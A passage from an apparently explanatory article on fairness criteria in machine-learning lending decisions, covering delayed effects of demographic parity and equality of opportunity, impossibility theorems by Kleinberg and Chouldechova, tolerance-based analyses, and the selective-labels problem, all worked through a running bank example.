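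In Theorem 5, by contrast, both groups respond to decisions in the same way, but unqualified people in the disadvantaged group tend to have lower scores than those in the other group. Qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both. The bank therefore recognises and refuses more of the unqualified people in the disadvantaged group, so fewer of them get the loan that would have made them qualified. The theorem also requires the gain on a good loan to be large enough relative to the loss on a bad one. Otherwise the bank would accept hardly any unqualified people from either group, and the difference in scores would have little effect. Under the theorem's conditions, equality of opportunity always narrows the gap without reversing it, while demographic parity may reverse it.

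None of the theorems covers the mixed cases, in which acceptance helps the qualified and discourages the unqualified, or the reverse. These cases may well be common. For instance, a first loan might teach an unqualified borrower to manage debt but tempt a qualified one to borrow too much. Zhang and colleagues found that small changes in the numbers could reverse the conclusion in such cases.

### Simulated borrowers with real credit scores

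Zhang and colleagues also ran their model on the FICO scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, comparing white and African American borrowers. The scores and initial repayment rates came from the data. The transition probabilities were assumptions, and all of them made people more likely to be qualified later if they were accepted.

When both groups had the same transition probabilities, African American borrowers remained the disadvantaged group under the profit-maximising policy. Demographic parity generally brought the repayment rates close together, whatever the probabilities. The effect of equality of opportunity depended on T10, the chance that a creditworthy person who is refused a loan stays creditworthy. It also led to equal rates when T10 was high, but when T10 was low, it made the inequality worse as T01, the chance that a loan turns an unqualified borrower into a qualified one,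 increased.

This does not contradict Theorem 5, which assumes that creditworthy people in both groups have the same scores. That assumption fails in the FICO data, since a common cut-off accepts creditworthy black applicants at a lower rate. The theorem's reassuring result about equality of opportunity may therefore not hold for actual American borrowers.

The gap grew when Zhang and colleagues gave African American borrowers lower transition probabilities, meaning lower chances of becoming or staying creditworthy. In that case, a lender's choice of fairness constraint may matter less than whatever lowers those chances.

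### Two ways to equalize acceptance

Demographic parity can help or harm depending on how an institution reaches it. Mouzannar and colleagues study an institution that, like the perfect lender described earlier, knows exactly who is qualified. It can reach demographic parity by rejecting qualified people from the advantaged group, which they call under-acceptance, or by accepting unqualified people from the disadvantaged group, which they call over-acceptance.

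For a bank with perfect knowledge in the running example, both cost the same if c is 0.5. If c were 0.6, turning away 300 good borrowers from group 1 would cost 120 and lending to 300 bad ones from group 0 would cost 180, so the bank would choose under-acceptance. The more a default costs, the more likely a profit-seeking lender is to reach equality by lending less. With c at 0.5 and the leg-up probabilities, the next round looks like this:

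| Policy | Loans to group 1 | Loans to group 0 | Reward | Group 1 next | Group 0 next | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 600 | 300 | 450 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Under-acceptance | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Over-acceptance | 600 | 600 | 300 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

Both versions of demographic parity reduce the gap to 0.18, but under-acceptance does so entirely by making group 1 worse off. Over-acceptance leaves 120 more people qualified.

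With these numbers, both groups would eventually reach 50% under all three policies. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that when an unconstrained institution would bring about equality, under-acceptance does too but can only reduce the institution's profit. Over-acceptance may prevent equality, but if it instead speeds up slow progress toward equality, the institution can earn more in total than it would without the constraint.

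They think it is more realistic that a group can get stuck. Suppose any group with a qualification rate above 45% tends towards 60%, and any group below it tends towards 30%. Groups that start at 60% and 30% will then stay there, even if the bank never makes a mistake. This might happen because young people in a group with few successful borrowers see little point in building up a good record.

Under-acceptance doesn't change how the bank treats the disadvantaged group, so that group stays at 30%. The advantaged group gets fewer loans and falls to the same level. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that under-acceptance makes the groups equal from almost any starting point, provided that staying qualified is at least as easy as becoming qualified. Over-acceptance doesn't change how the bank treats the advantaged group, so that group stays at 60%. The groups then become equal only if the disadvantaged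 group rises to that level, which is not guaranteed.

These results bear on a long dispute about affirmative action in American universities. Supporters of the "mismatch" hypothesis claim that admitting less-prepared students to demanding institutions reduces the number who eventually succeed. In the model, they are right unless over-acceptance brings the groups' qualification rates together. The model helps state the disagreement but does not settle it, because it does not specify how people respond to being accepted.

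### Loans that harm the borrower

The leg-up numbers are based on the assumption that a loan improves the prospects even of someone who cannot repay it. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) assume instead that a borrower's credit score rises after a repayment and falls after a default. They study how one round of decisions changes a group's average score, and say that a policy causes "active harm" if the average falls.

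As a lender approves more applicants from a group, starting with the safest, the group's average score first rises because most of the early borrowers repay. It then falls as riskier people get loans. Beyond a certain acceptance rate, the average is lower than if nobody had borrowed.

Liu and colleagues assume that banks are more cautious than borrowers need to be, since a bank can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. A lender that maximises profit therefore never causes active harm, although it may lend a group much less than the amount that would raise its average score most. A fairness constraint that makes the lender lend somewhat more to the disadvantaged group improves that group's average score, but one that makes it lend much more can exceed that amount and cause harm. Both demographic parity and equality of opportunity can have either result.

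Equality of opportunity can also make a bank lend less to the disadvantaged group. Suppose that group has few creditworthy members, but most of them have excellent records. A profit-maximizing bank may accept 90% of its creditworthy members and only 80% of those in the other group. To equalize the two rates, the bank may refuse some people in the disadvantaged group whom it would otherwise have accepted. Demographic parity cannot have this effect as long as the disadvantaged group has the lower overall acceptance rate.

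Liu and colleagues tested their model on FICO scores, with a population that was 18% black and 82% white. They assumed that a repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and a default subtracts 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds.

- If a default cost the bank four times what it gained from a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers.
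- If a default cost it ten times as much, demographic parity did no active harm, because the bank was too cautious to lend that freely to anyone.
- Equality of opportunity did no active harm in either case.

Under the same assumptions, the bank in the running example harms group 0. It makes 180 loans that are repaid and 160 that default, so the group's average score changes by (180 × 75 − 160 × 150)/1,000 = −10.5 points. If the bank reaches equality of opportunity by accepting 240 qualified and 220 unqualified people, the average falls by 15 points. The 120 extra loans, which increased the group's qualification rate in the leg-up case, lower its average score further here. The bank causes harm even without a constraint because it breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.5, whereas borrowers break even at two thirds. Liu and colleagues expect banks to be more cautious than this.

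The two models therefore differ in what happens to a borrower who cannot repay. The leg-up assumption may be right despite the default if the loan pays for training or a tool that the borrower keeps. A defaulted loan for a holiday probably leaves the borrower with only a damaged credit record. A microlender and a credit card company could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same constraint.

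Liu and colleagues give one reason to favour constraints even when their effects are uncertain. If a bank systematically underestimates the scores of the disadvantaged group, it lends that group less than it should even by its own standards, so lending can increase further before it does harm.

### Equal every year but not over two years

Changing qualification rates also make equality of opportunity harder to interpret. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes a Google simulation that extended the lending model of Liu and colleagues to many rounds. The lender equalized the groups' true positive rates in every round, but the rates over the whole simulation were unequal.

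Suppose 600 people in group 1 are qualified in each of two years, while the number in group 0 rises from 300 to 600. The bank accepts 80% of qualified people in each group in the first year and 50% in the second, when money is short. Over both years, it accepts 780 of 1,200 in group 1, or 65%, and 540 of 900 in group 0, or 60%. Group 0 has the lower rate because a larger share of its qualified members applied in the second year.

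Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The overall difference is hard to see as unfair, because in each year qualified applicants from both groups faced the same odds. An auditor who pools several years of data may therefore find a gap that the lender did not have in any single year.

### Policies that aim at equal qualifications

If equal qualifications are the goal, an institution could pursue them directly instead of hoping that some other criterion will bring them about. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is possible in their model only if the groups' transition probabilities are not too different. With the leg-up numbers, a bank that always refused everyone would bring a group's qualification rate to 25%, and one that always accepted everyone would bring it to 75%. With suitable cut-offs, the bank can bring both groups to any rate in between. (The printed proposition calls its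 limits qualification rates, but they are ratios of unqualified to qualified people, here 3 and 1/3.)

Now suppose that group 0 faces greater obstacles, so that its probabilities are T00 = 0.05, T01 = 0.1, T10 = 0.5 and T11 = 0.6. Its rate would settle at 9% if the bank refused everyone and at 20% if it accepted everyone. No lending policy could make the groups equal, because group 1's rate never falls below 25%. Only a change in the probabilities would help, for example through training or support for people after a refusal. Zhang and colleagues prove that raising any of the four probabilities always raises the group's long-run rate.

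Even where equality is possible, pursuing it without other limits can justify grossly unfair decisions. With the original leg-up numbers, the bank could refuse everyone in group 1 and accept everyone in group 0. After one round, the qualification rates would be 0.46 and 0.48, within a tolerance of 0.05, but the bank would have denied loans to 600 creditworthy people because of their group. Qualification parity therefore needs to be paired with a criterion that protects current applicants.

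Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, combine a long-term aim with a short-term one. Their long-term criterion, "qualification gain parity", requires both groups to have the same average gain in qualification over the whole period. By itself, it would preserve the initial gap, since groups that start at 60% and 30% and both gain five points end at 65% and 35%. They therefore offer a second version that counts the initial difference as part of the gain, so that equal total gains mean equal final qualifications.

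Their short-term criterion, "benefit fairness", gives people in different groups the same chance of acceptance if acceptance would improve their qualifications by the same amount. It suits a training course better than a loan. In the leg-up example, a loan raises everybody's chance of being qualified by 0.2, so the bank would have to give all applicants the same chance of a loan, including those almost certain to default.

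Lear and Zhang tested their policies in a lending simulation, with repayment probabilities learned from two real loan datasets. The policies that took initial differences into account brought the two groups' distributions of credit scores closer together than three alternatives did, including one that pursued only profit and one that pursued equality of opportunity. Without benefit fairness, the lender's profit was fairly close to that of the alternatives, but adding benefit fairness tended to reduce it.

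*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares a lender that aimed at equal true positive rates (equality of opportunity) with one that aimed at equal average wealth. In the simulation, people in a group that the lender often refuses gradually stop applying. The equality-of-opportunity lender met its target early, after which the constraint had no effect and the lender behaved like one that sought only profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. The best equal-wealth policy closed the wealth gap between men and women, served nearly everyone and still earned two thirds of the maximum profit.

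That result is less encouraging for qualification parity than it seems. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, each person's probability of default stayed the same throughout, so people became richer without becoming more likely to repay. A default also left a borrower's wealth unchanged, so generous lending could help borrowers but never hurt them. With the score penalties that Liu and colleagues assumed, lending to nearly everyone might have looked much worse.

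### Evidence about how people respond

The theorems and simulations show what would follow from different responses to a decision, but not how real people respond. Palit and colleagues explain that ordinary credit data cannot show this either, because they record one set of decisions under one acceptance rule. They do not follow the same people through later applications or show what those people would have done under another rule. Experimenting on real borrowers with policies expected to fail would be unethical and could break fair-lending law. Researchers therefore use simulations, whose results are only as good as the model of the environment, as *FairSense* (2025) warns of its own.

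The real-world evidence is indirect. Zhang and colleagues cite research on group lending, where borrowers take out loans together, which found that training and good leadership among borrowers can improve repayment. This suggests that a lender can strengthen the leg-up effect by supporting the people it accepts, but it does not show that a loan alone would improve repayment.

Mouzannar and colleagues point to a qualification gap that closed. In 1967, 13% of American men aged 25 and over had a bachelor's degree, compared with 8% of women. By 2015 the figures were 32% and 33%. One reported reason is Title IX, a 1972 law against sex discrimination in education, which led universities to drop quotas that had kept women out. The change took almost half a century, and both groups improved. But women's job prospects, family lives and expectations also changed, so we cannot tell from these figures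 how much of the improvement came from fairer admissions.

A lender could learn more by comparing applicants just above and just below its cut-off. They are nearly identical apart from the decision, so a difference in how they manage their debts a few years later would be good evidence of the loan's effect. The comparison would not show how a loan affects people far below the cut-off, whom demographic parity might require the lender to accept.

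## Which criteria can hold together

A lender can always satisfy both accuracy parity and equality of opportunity, even if the groups' qualification rates differ and its predictions are poor, although it may then have to treat unqualified applicants differently in the two groups. The best-known proofs that fairness criteria conflict concern other combinations, which include predictive parity or a related condition called calibration.

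### Qualification parity and the other two

Qualification parity depends only on the applicants, so it can hold alongside any criterion that the bank meets through its decisions, but it does not guarantee that the bank meets one. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and the bank lends to everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Its decisions are correct for half of each group, so qualification parity and accuracy parity both hold. But equality of opportunity fails, because the true positive rate is 1 in group 1 and 0 in group 0.

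A lender that classifies every applicant correctly satisfies accuracy parity and equality of opportunity however much qualification rates differ between groups, because its accuracy and true positive rate are 1 in every group.

### Why accuracy parity and equality of opportunity never conflict

Imperfect lenders can also satisfy both accuracy parity and equality of opportunity. Suppose the bank starts by refusing everyone. Its true positive rate is 0 in both groups, and its accuracy is 0.4 in group 1 and 0.7 in group 0, a gap of −0.3. It then gradually lowers the cut-off in each group, keeping the two true positive rates equal and using a lottery where several applicants have the same score. When it finally accepts everyone, its accuracy is 0.6 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 0, a gap of +0.3. Because the gap changes continuously from −0.3 to +0.3, it must be zero at some point along the way,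 where both criteria hold.

The argument works for any scores, including useless ones. A bank that tossed a coin for each applicant would have a true positive rate of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.5 in both groups.

In the running example, accuracy parity and equality of opportunity both hold almost exactly at the cut-offs that are most profitable under equality of opportunity, 0.57 and 0.40. The bank's accuracy is then 0.712 for group 1 and 0.711 for group 0.

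### What happens to the unqualified

Write t for the true positive rate that the groups share and a for the accuracy they share. Rearranging the formula for accuracy gives

TNR_i = t + (a − t)/(1 − p_i)

Subtracting one group from the other gives

TNR_1 − TNR_0 = (a − t) × (p_1 − p_0) / [(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_0)]

If the qualification rates are equal, the right-hand side is zero. Accuracy parity and equality of opportunity together then imply equalized odds. (The rates must also be below 1, since otherwise there are no unqualified people to compare.)

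If the qualification rates differ, the right-hand side is zero only when a = t, and the true negative rate then equals t as well. Starting from equalized odds leads to the same condition, because the gap in accuracy is then

Δ = (p_1 − p_0) × (TPR − TNR)

If a bank satisfies equalized odds but qualification rates differ between groups, it satisfies accuracy parity only if it recognises qualified and unqualified people equally well. With the cut-offs of 0.57 and 0.40, the bank comes very close to doing so, since its rates of correct classification for qualified and unqualified people in each group are all between 0.71 and 0.72.

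At any other point, a bank that satisfies both criteria treats unqualified people in the two groups differently. For example, it might keep its current decisions about group 1 and raise the true positive rate in group 0 to 0.8, with accuracy still at 0.72.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 480 of 600 | 240 of 300 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 160 of 400 | 220 of 700 |
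| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Share of the unqualified accepted | 40% | 31.4% |

The bank would need better information about group 0 to do this. With its present scores, a cut-off of 0.40 approves 213 qualified and 202 unqualified people. Everyone below that cut-off has less than a 40% chance of repaying, so approving another 27 qualified people would mean also approving more than 40 unqualified ones. The bank would then make over 240 bad loans in group 0 instead of 220, and its accuracy there would fall below 0.70.

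The bank's present policy already accepts 40% of the unqualified in group 1 and 23% in group 0. Compared with that policy, the difference between 40% and 31.4% is not a new unfairness, since the gap would shrink from 17 percentage points to 9.

Accuracy parity can lead a bank that treats equally qualified people alike to start treating them unequally. For example, a bank might accept 80% of the qualified and 40% of the unqualified in both groups, with an accuracy of 0.72 for group 1 and 0.66 for group 0. If it cannot get better information about group 0, it could reach accuracy parity by making 60 more bad loans per 1,000 applicants in group 1. It would then accept 55% of the unqualified in group 1 but still 40% in group 0. This would help nobody in group 0, and the bank would be treating unqualified people unequally only to offset a difference in qualification rates. The bank should give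 up accuracy parity in such a case.

Either group can have the higher acceptance rate among unqualified people. With a true positive rate of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.88 in both groups, the bank would accept 8.6% of unqualified people from group 0 and none from group 1.

### All three criteria and "total fairness"

Qualification parity means that the groups have the same qualification rate. If they also have the same true positive rate and the same true negative rate, each of the four combinations of qualification and decision has the same share in both groups, so every criterion calculated from those shares also holds.

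That includes all five parts of what Berk and colleagues call "total fairness". In the terms used here, the five are:

- accuracy parity
- demographic parity
- equalized odds
- equal shares of qualified people among the accepted, and equal shares among the rejected
- equal ratios of false negatives to false positives

Total fairness is impossible when qualification rates differ. Let s be the share of a group that the bank accepts, v the share of qualified people among those accepted, and u the share among those rejected. Then

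p_i = s × v + (1 − s) × u

Total fairness requires s, v and u to be the same in both groups, which makes p_i the same too. If p_i differs between the groups, better predictions do not make total fairness possible, since even a lender that predicts repayment perfectly fails demographic parity.

When qualification rates are equal, total fairness is possible but may be of little use. In an example from Berk and colleagues, 80% of 500 men and 80% of 50 women fail on parole, and an algorithm that predicts failure for everybody satisfies nearly all the criteria but is useless. If 100 more men are added and all of them fail, the prediction is right for 83% of the men and 80% of the women, so even this fairness no longer holds. Berk and colleagues expect qualification rates to differ between the groups usually compared in almost any criminal justice application.

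Groups can still differ in other ways under total fairness. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if the groups' data differ, satisfying any finite list of criteria leaves some further comparison on which the groups differ. This does not contradict the result about the four combinations, because a few numbers fully describe a table with four cells, while applicants' files can vary in endlessly many ways. For example, a bank could accept the same shares in both groups but rely on income in one and on past repayments in the other. The theorem's name for such differences, "residual unfairness", is too strong, since groups can differ in ways that have no bearing on a loan. Matsui Smola and Smola say that whether a difference matters depends on the use case.

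### Calibration and the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues

Researchers in educational testing had found conflicts between fairness criteria by the 1970s. The modern debate began with the COMPAS dispute and with Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They study scores between 0 and 1 that serve as probabilities, and consider three conditions:

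- **Calibration within groups.** Among the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.7, 70% are qualified.
- **Balance for the positive class.** Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem states that if a score meets all three conditions, either the qualification rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly.

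The proof is short. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x that of unqualified people. By the balance conditions, both are the same in the two groups. By calibration, the average score of a whole group equals its qualification rate, so

p_i = p_i × y + (1 − p_i) × x

which rearranges to

x = (1 − y) × p_i/(1 − p_i)

This must hold for both groups with the same x and y. If p_1 and p_0 differ, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0. Every qualified person then has a score of 1 and every unqualified person a score of 0.

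In the running example, suppose qualified people score 0.7 on average in both groups. For the scores to be calibrated, unqualified people must average 0.45 in group 1 and 0.13 in group 0, so an applicant who cannot repay would look much safer in group 1.

The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues does not involve accuracy parity. One of its conditions, balance for the positive class, resembles equality of opportunity, but the proof also requires calibration and balance for the negative class. Kleinberg and colleagues left open when calibration can hold with only one kind of balance.

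If the groups have equal qualification rates, all three conditions can hold together, because the bank can give everyone the same score. A more informative score that meets all three may not exist. When everyone with the same file must get the same score, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Predictive parity and the theorem of Chouldechova

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a similar result about predictive parity and equalized odds for yes-or-no decisions.

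Let v again be the share of accepted people who are qualified. For each qualified person it accepts, the bank accepts (1 − v)/v unqualified ones. It accepts a share p_i × TPR_i of the group who are qualified, so

(1 − p_i) × FPR_i = p_i × TPR_i × (1 − v)/v

where FPR_i = 1 − TNR_i is the share of the unqualified whom the bank accepts. Dividing by 1 − p_i gives

FPR_i = p_i/(1 − p_i) × (1 − v)/v × TPR_i

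If v and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, the false positive rate must be proportional to p_i/(1 − p_i), the odds that a member of group i is qualified. These odds are 1.5 in group 1 and 0.43 in group 0. An unqualified person is therefore three and a half times as likely to get a loan in group 1 as in group 0, which violates equalized odds.

According to Matsui Smola and Smola, when qualification rates differ between groups, a bank can satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds only if it accepts no qualified people or no unqualified ones. Many summaries give perfect prediction as the only such case, but a bank that accepted half of the qualified people in each group and nobody else would also satisfy both criteria, while wrongly refusing 450 people.

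Equality of opportunity on its own is compatible with predictive parity. If the bank accepted 240 qualified and 80 unqualified people from group 0 and kept its decisions about group 1, both groups would have a true positive rate of 0.8, and 75% of the people accepted from each group would repay. But the bank's accuracy would be 0.86 for group 0 and 0.72 for group 1.

Adding accuracy parity to these two criteria makes them impossible to satisfy without perfect decisions. With equal values of t and v, the bank makes the same number of mistakes per qualified applicant in each group:

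(1 − t) + t × (1 − v)/v

Group 1 has twice as many qualified applicants, so the bank makes twice as many mistakes there, 280 compared with 140. The error rates can be equal only if there are no mistakes. Accuracy parity and equality of opportunity can hold together, but not with predictive parity as well.

Calibration is easy to confuse with predictive parity, but a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given cut-off, as Chouldechova points out. The bank's scores are calibrated, so an applicant with a score of 0.6 has a 60% chance of repaying in either group. The current cut-off is 0.5 for both groups, but a larger share of the accepted applicants in group 1 score far above it. As a result, 75% of accepted applicants in group 1 repay, compared with 53% in group 0.

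Chouldechova also shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal sentences. If a high risk score adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the difference in average sentence between groups is that amount times the difference in the rate of high scores. ProPublica found that among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had medium or high COMPAS scores. If such a score added 12 months, these Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average than the white defendants. She found that a large imbalance remained even at a threshold for high risk much higher than ProPublica's, which some of Northpointe's defenders had criticized as too low.

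### The cost of enforcing predictive parity

When the criteria conflict, choosing predictive parity and accepting unequal error rates can be bad for applicants. In the running example, the bank could raise the cut-off for group 0 until 75% of the people it accepted from that group repaid. Everyone the bank currently accepts has at least an even chance of repaying, so the people it dropped would include at least as many creditworthy borrowers as uncreditworthy ones. At most 30 of the 180 creditworthy borrowers in group 0 would keep their loans.

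The bank could instead try to bring the repayment share in group 1 down to 53%. Lowering the cut-off cannot achieve this, because 60% of the whole group would repay. The bank would have to turn away some of the group's most promising applicants. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz prove in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* that a decision-maker's best policy under predictive parity can be to accept only people below a cut-off in one group. They also consider sufficiency, a stricter criterion that requires equal shares of qualified people among the rejected too. The best policy then rejects some people who are more promising than those it accepts in every group but one.

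The best policy under equality of opportunity always favours the more promising applicants within each group. That is a good reason to prefer equality of opportunity to a criterion that can require the opposite, when a lender cannot satisfy both.

### How much conflict remains if small gaps are acceptable

The theorems concern exact equality, which hardly any institution needs. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) ask how much easier it is to satisfy the criteria together when some difference between groups is allowed. They first consider a bank that wants the gaps in accuracy, true positive rate and true negative rate each to be at most γ.

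The gap in accuracy consists of (p_1 − p_0) × (TPR_1 − TNR_1) and a weighted average of the other two gaps. That average can offset up to γ, and the total may be as large as γ. The bank can therefore meet all three requirements if

|TPR_1 − TNR_1| ≤ 2γ/|p_1 − p_0|

With exact equality, the two rates had to be the same. With a tolerance of 0.05 and the bank's qualification gap of 0.3, they can differ by a third. Bell and colleagues calculate what share of all possible pairs of rates satisfies the condition. Writing ε for the size of the qualification gap, the share is

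4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε²

as long as 2γ is at most ε. Above that point, every pair qualifies. Applying the formula to the bank and to the qualification gaps that Matsui Smola and Smola report for three common datasets gives these results:

| Data and groups | Qualification gap | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian incomes, white and non-white people | 0.086 | 41% | 100% |
| COMPAS, Black and white defendants | 0.132 | 28% | 94% |
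| Adult (incomes), men and women | 0.199 | 19% | 75% |
| The bank in the running example | 0.300 | 13% | 56% |

When qualification rates differ between groups by amounts found in real data, a tolerance of five percentage points removes most of the conflict between accuracy parity and equalized odds. "Most" here refers to the share of possible combinations of true and false positive rates, not of policies that an institution could carry out with its data. Half of these combinations are worse than random guessing.

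Predictive parity is harder to add. Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for it, so they divided every rate into steps of one percentage point and used a computer to count the combinations with small gaps in false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive parity. Across all pairs of qualification rates, the count rose from 3,640 when no gap was allowed to 199,314 when gaps of up to 0.1 were allowed. With gaps of up to 0.05, they found many solutions as long as the qualification rates differed by less than 0.2. There were also more solutions when predictions were better, with 7,554 when fewer than a quarter of the accepted people were qualified and 10,007 when at least three quarters were.

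The bank's gap of 0.3 is beyond that range, and it would need far better predictions. For instance, it would meet all three requirements at a tolerance of 0.05 with these decisions:

| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 480 of 600 (0.80) | 255 of 300 (0.85) | −0.05 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 40 of 400 (0.10) | 35 of 700 (0.05) | 0.05 |
| Share of accepted people who are qualified | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
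| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.92 | −0.08 |

At present it accepts 160 unqualified people from each group. Even with the better decisions, it would fail accuracy parity.

### Tests on real data

Bell and colleagues then asked, for each of five real datasets, whether a selection of a given size could have small gaps in all three measures if at most 70% of the people selected had the outcome in question.

| Outcome and groups | Rate in each group | Selection sizes that worked |
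|---|---|---|
| Loan default in Taiwan, women and men | 21%, 24% | all |
| Ukrainian maths exam, urban and rural students | 28%, 40% | 5–90% of people |
| Travel time in New York, four racial groups | from 49% to 69% | 5–55% |
| Diabetes in Bangladesh, men and women | 45%, 90% | 5–10% |
| Ukrainian language exam, women and men | 4%, 11% | none |
| German exam in Ukraine, urban and rural students | 9%, 27% | none |

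The language exam had no solution even though the rates differ by only six points. Such cases are difficult because Chouldechova's equation contains the odds rather than the rates. Going from 40% to 50% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while going from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25. The same gap in percentage points therefore makes the criteria harder to satisfy together when the outcome is rare.

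The solution for diabetes shows a weakness of fixed tolerances. If an institution selects very few people, all its true positive rates are low, so the gaps between them are small. A lender that accepted 5% of the qualified people in group 1 and 1% of those in group 0 would have a gap of only 0.04, but a qualified person in group 1 would be five times as likely to get a loan. Such a lender should also check the ratio of the rates.

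A more serious limitation is that the computer used each person's outcome to choose the selections. This proves fair selections exist, but a lender has to find them using only the applicants' files. Bell and colleagues note that a model could always pick the right people by their position in the dataset, which wouldn't help with new applicants. An earlier study they cite, by Rodolfa and colleagues, provides somewhat better evidence. In four public-policy projects, the researchers found models with fair false negative rates that were no less precise.

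### Where better predictions help

Kleinberg and colleagues prove an approximate version of their theorem, which shows how good a score has to be. If each of their three conditions holds to within a proportion ε, then either the qualification rates differ by at most f(ε), or qualified people in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

The bank's qualification gap is 0.3. At a tolerance of 1%, f is 0.105, which is smaller than the gap, so the bank's qualified applicants would need an average score of about 0.9. At 5%, f is 0.32, which is larger than the gap, so the theorem does not restrict the bank's scores.

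Matsui Smola and Smola give a bound that is still useful at a five-point tolerance. If a calibrated score has balance gaps of at most 0.05, measured as plain differences, its average distance from the truth can be at most 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17. If the bank used only its present decisions as scores, giving each accepted or rejected person the share of qualified people in their category, the average distance would be 0.40 in group 1 and 0.37 in group 0. Both exceed 0.17, so predictions this rough cannot meet even a five-point tolerance.

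Some conflicts shrink as predictions improve, and others do not. The table assumes that qualification rates differ.

| Combination | When it can hold exactly | Effect of better predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy parity and equality of opportunity | always | no conflict to remove |
| Accuracy parity and equalized odds | if TPR = TNR | the gap vanishes as both rates approach 1 |
| Predictive parity and equalized odds | if the bank accepts no unqualified people, or no qualified ones | conflict disappears with perfect predictions |
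| Accuracy parity, equality of opportunity and predictive parity | if every decision is correct | conflict disappears with perfect predictions |
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | if decisions are unrelated to qualification | conflict grows |
| Total fairness | never | none |

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds because, under equalized odds, the gap in acceptance rates is (p_1 − p_0) × (TPR − FPR). The better the bank distinguishes qualified from unqualified people, the larger the gap. Matsui Smola and Smola use this to calculate a minimum error rate. In the running example, a bank that satisfied equalized odds and came within five points of demographic parity would misjudge at least 37.5% of applicants, however good its data. It now misjudges 28%, and would misjudge 45% if it refused everyone.

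Conflicts that only perfect predictions would remove also persist in practice, because people with identical files can have different outcomes. But lenders can reduce these conflicts. On the three datasets in the earlier table, Matsui Smola and Smola looked for the most informative decisions with exactly equal error rates across groups, measuring information by TPR − FPR. For the group that was harder to predict, these decisions were as informative as any cut-off on the same scores could be. The whole loss of information fell on the group that was easier to predict. These results suggest that, to lose less under equalized odds, a lender should first improve its information about the group it predicts worst.

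## Measuring the gaps when only accepted applicants reveal their outcomes

Almost every figure for the bank so far depends on how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, which no lender knows. This is called the problem of selective labels. The bank knows that 480 of its 640 borrowers in group 1 repaid, and 180 of its 340 in group 0, but not that it refused 120 applicants in each group who would have repaid, because people without a loan have nothing to repay.

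The same thing happens wherever a decision determines whether anyone learns if it was right. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives the example of a university, which learns how well a student does only if it admits the student. Similarly, a hospital confirms a diagnosis only in the patients it tests. Econometricians have worked on such data since the 1970s. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing the problem for machine learning in 2017.

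Measuring qualification parity, accuracy parity or equality of opportunity requires the outcomes of rejected applicants. Demographic parity can be measured without them because it needs only the decisions, and so can predictive parity because it concerns only accepted applicants.

### What the accepted applicants seem to show

The easiest method is to treat the accepted applicants as if they were all the applicants. Credit analysts call this the "known good-bad" approach, according to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). For the bank, it produces incorrect values for all three gaps.

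| Criterion | True gap | Gap among accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification parity | 0.30 | 0.75 − 0.53 = 0.22 |
| Accuracy parity | 0 | 0.75 − 0.53 = 0.22 |
| Equality of opportunity | 0.20 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The first two results are the same because an acceptance is correct exactly when the person is qualified. Accuracy among accepted people therefore equals their qualification rate, and both gaps are the gap in predictive parity. The third result is zero for any lender because the comparison includes only people the lender accepted.

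A lender that tries to close these measured gaps can make the true disparity worse. Suppose the bank leaves group 1 alone and cuts its lending in group 0 to 40 people, of whom 30 repay. In both groups, 75% of borrowers now repay, so all three measured gaps are zero. The true gap in qualification is still 0.30, and the true gap in opportunity has grown from 0.20 to 0.70 because the bank now refuses 270 of the 300 creditworthy applicants in group 0. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm can hide a disparity in this way without anyone intending it.

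The bank's records don't show how many of the 360 applicants it refused in group 1 and the 660 in group 0 would have repaid. If the bank assumes nothing about them, the gap in opportunity could be anything from −0.43 to 0.79, and the gaps in accuracy and qualification could each be anything from −0.36 to 0.66. More applicants of the same kind would not narrow these ranges, because the bank would refuse most of the new ones too.

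### Filling in the missing outcomes

Valdrighi and colleagues have the lender predict the missing outcomes. It uses the real outcome for everyone it accepted and a prediction for everyone it refused, then calculates the gaps as if all the outcomes were real. Their Theorem 3.2 gives the resulting error. Only two quantities for each group matter:

- r_i is the share of group i that the bank refuses.
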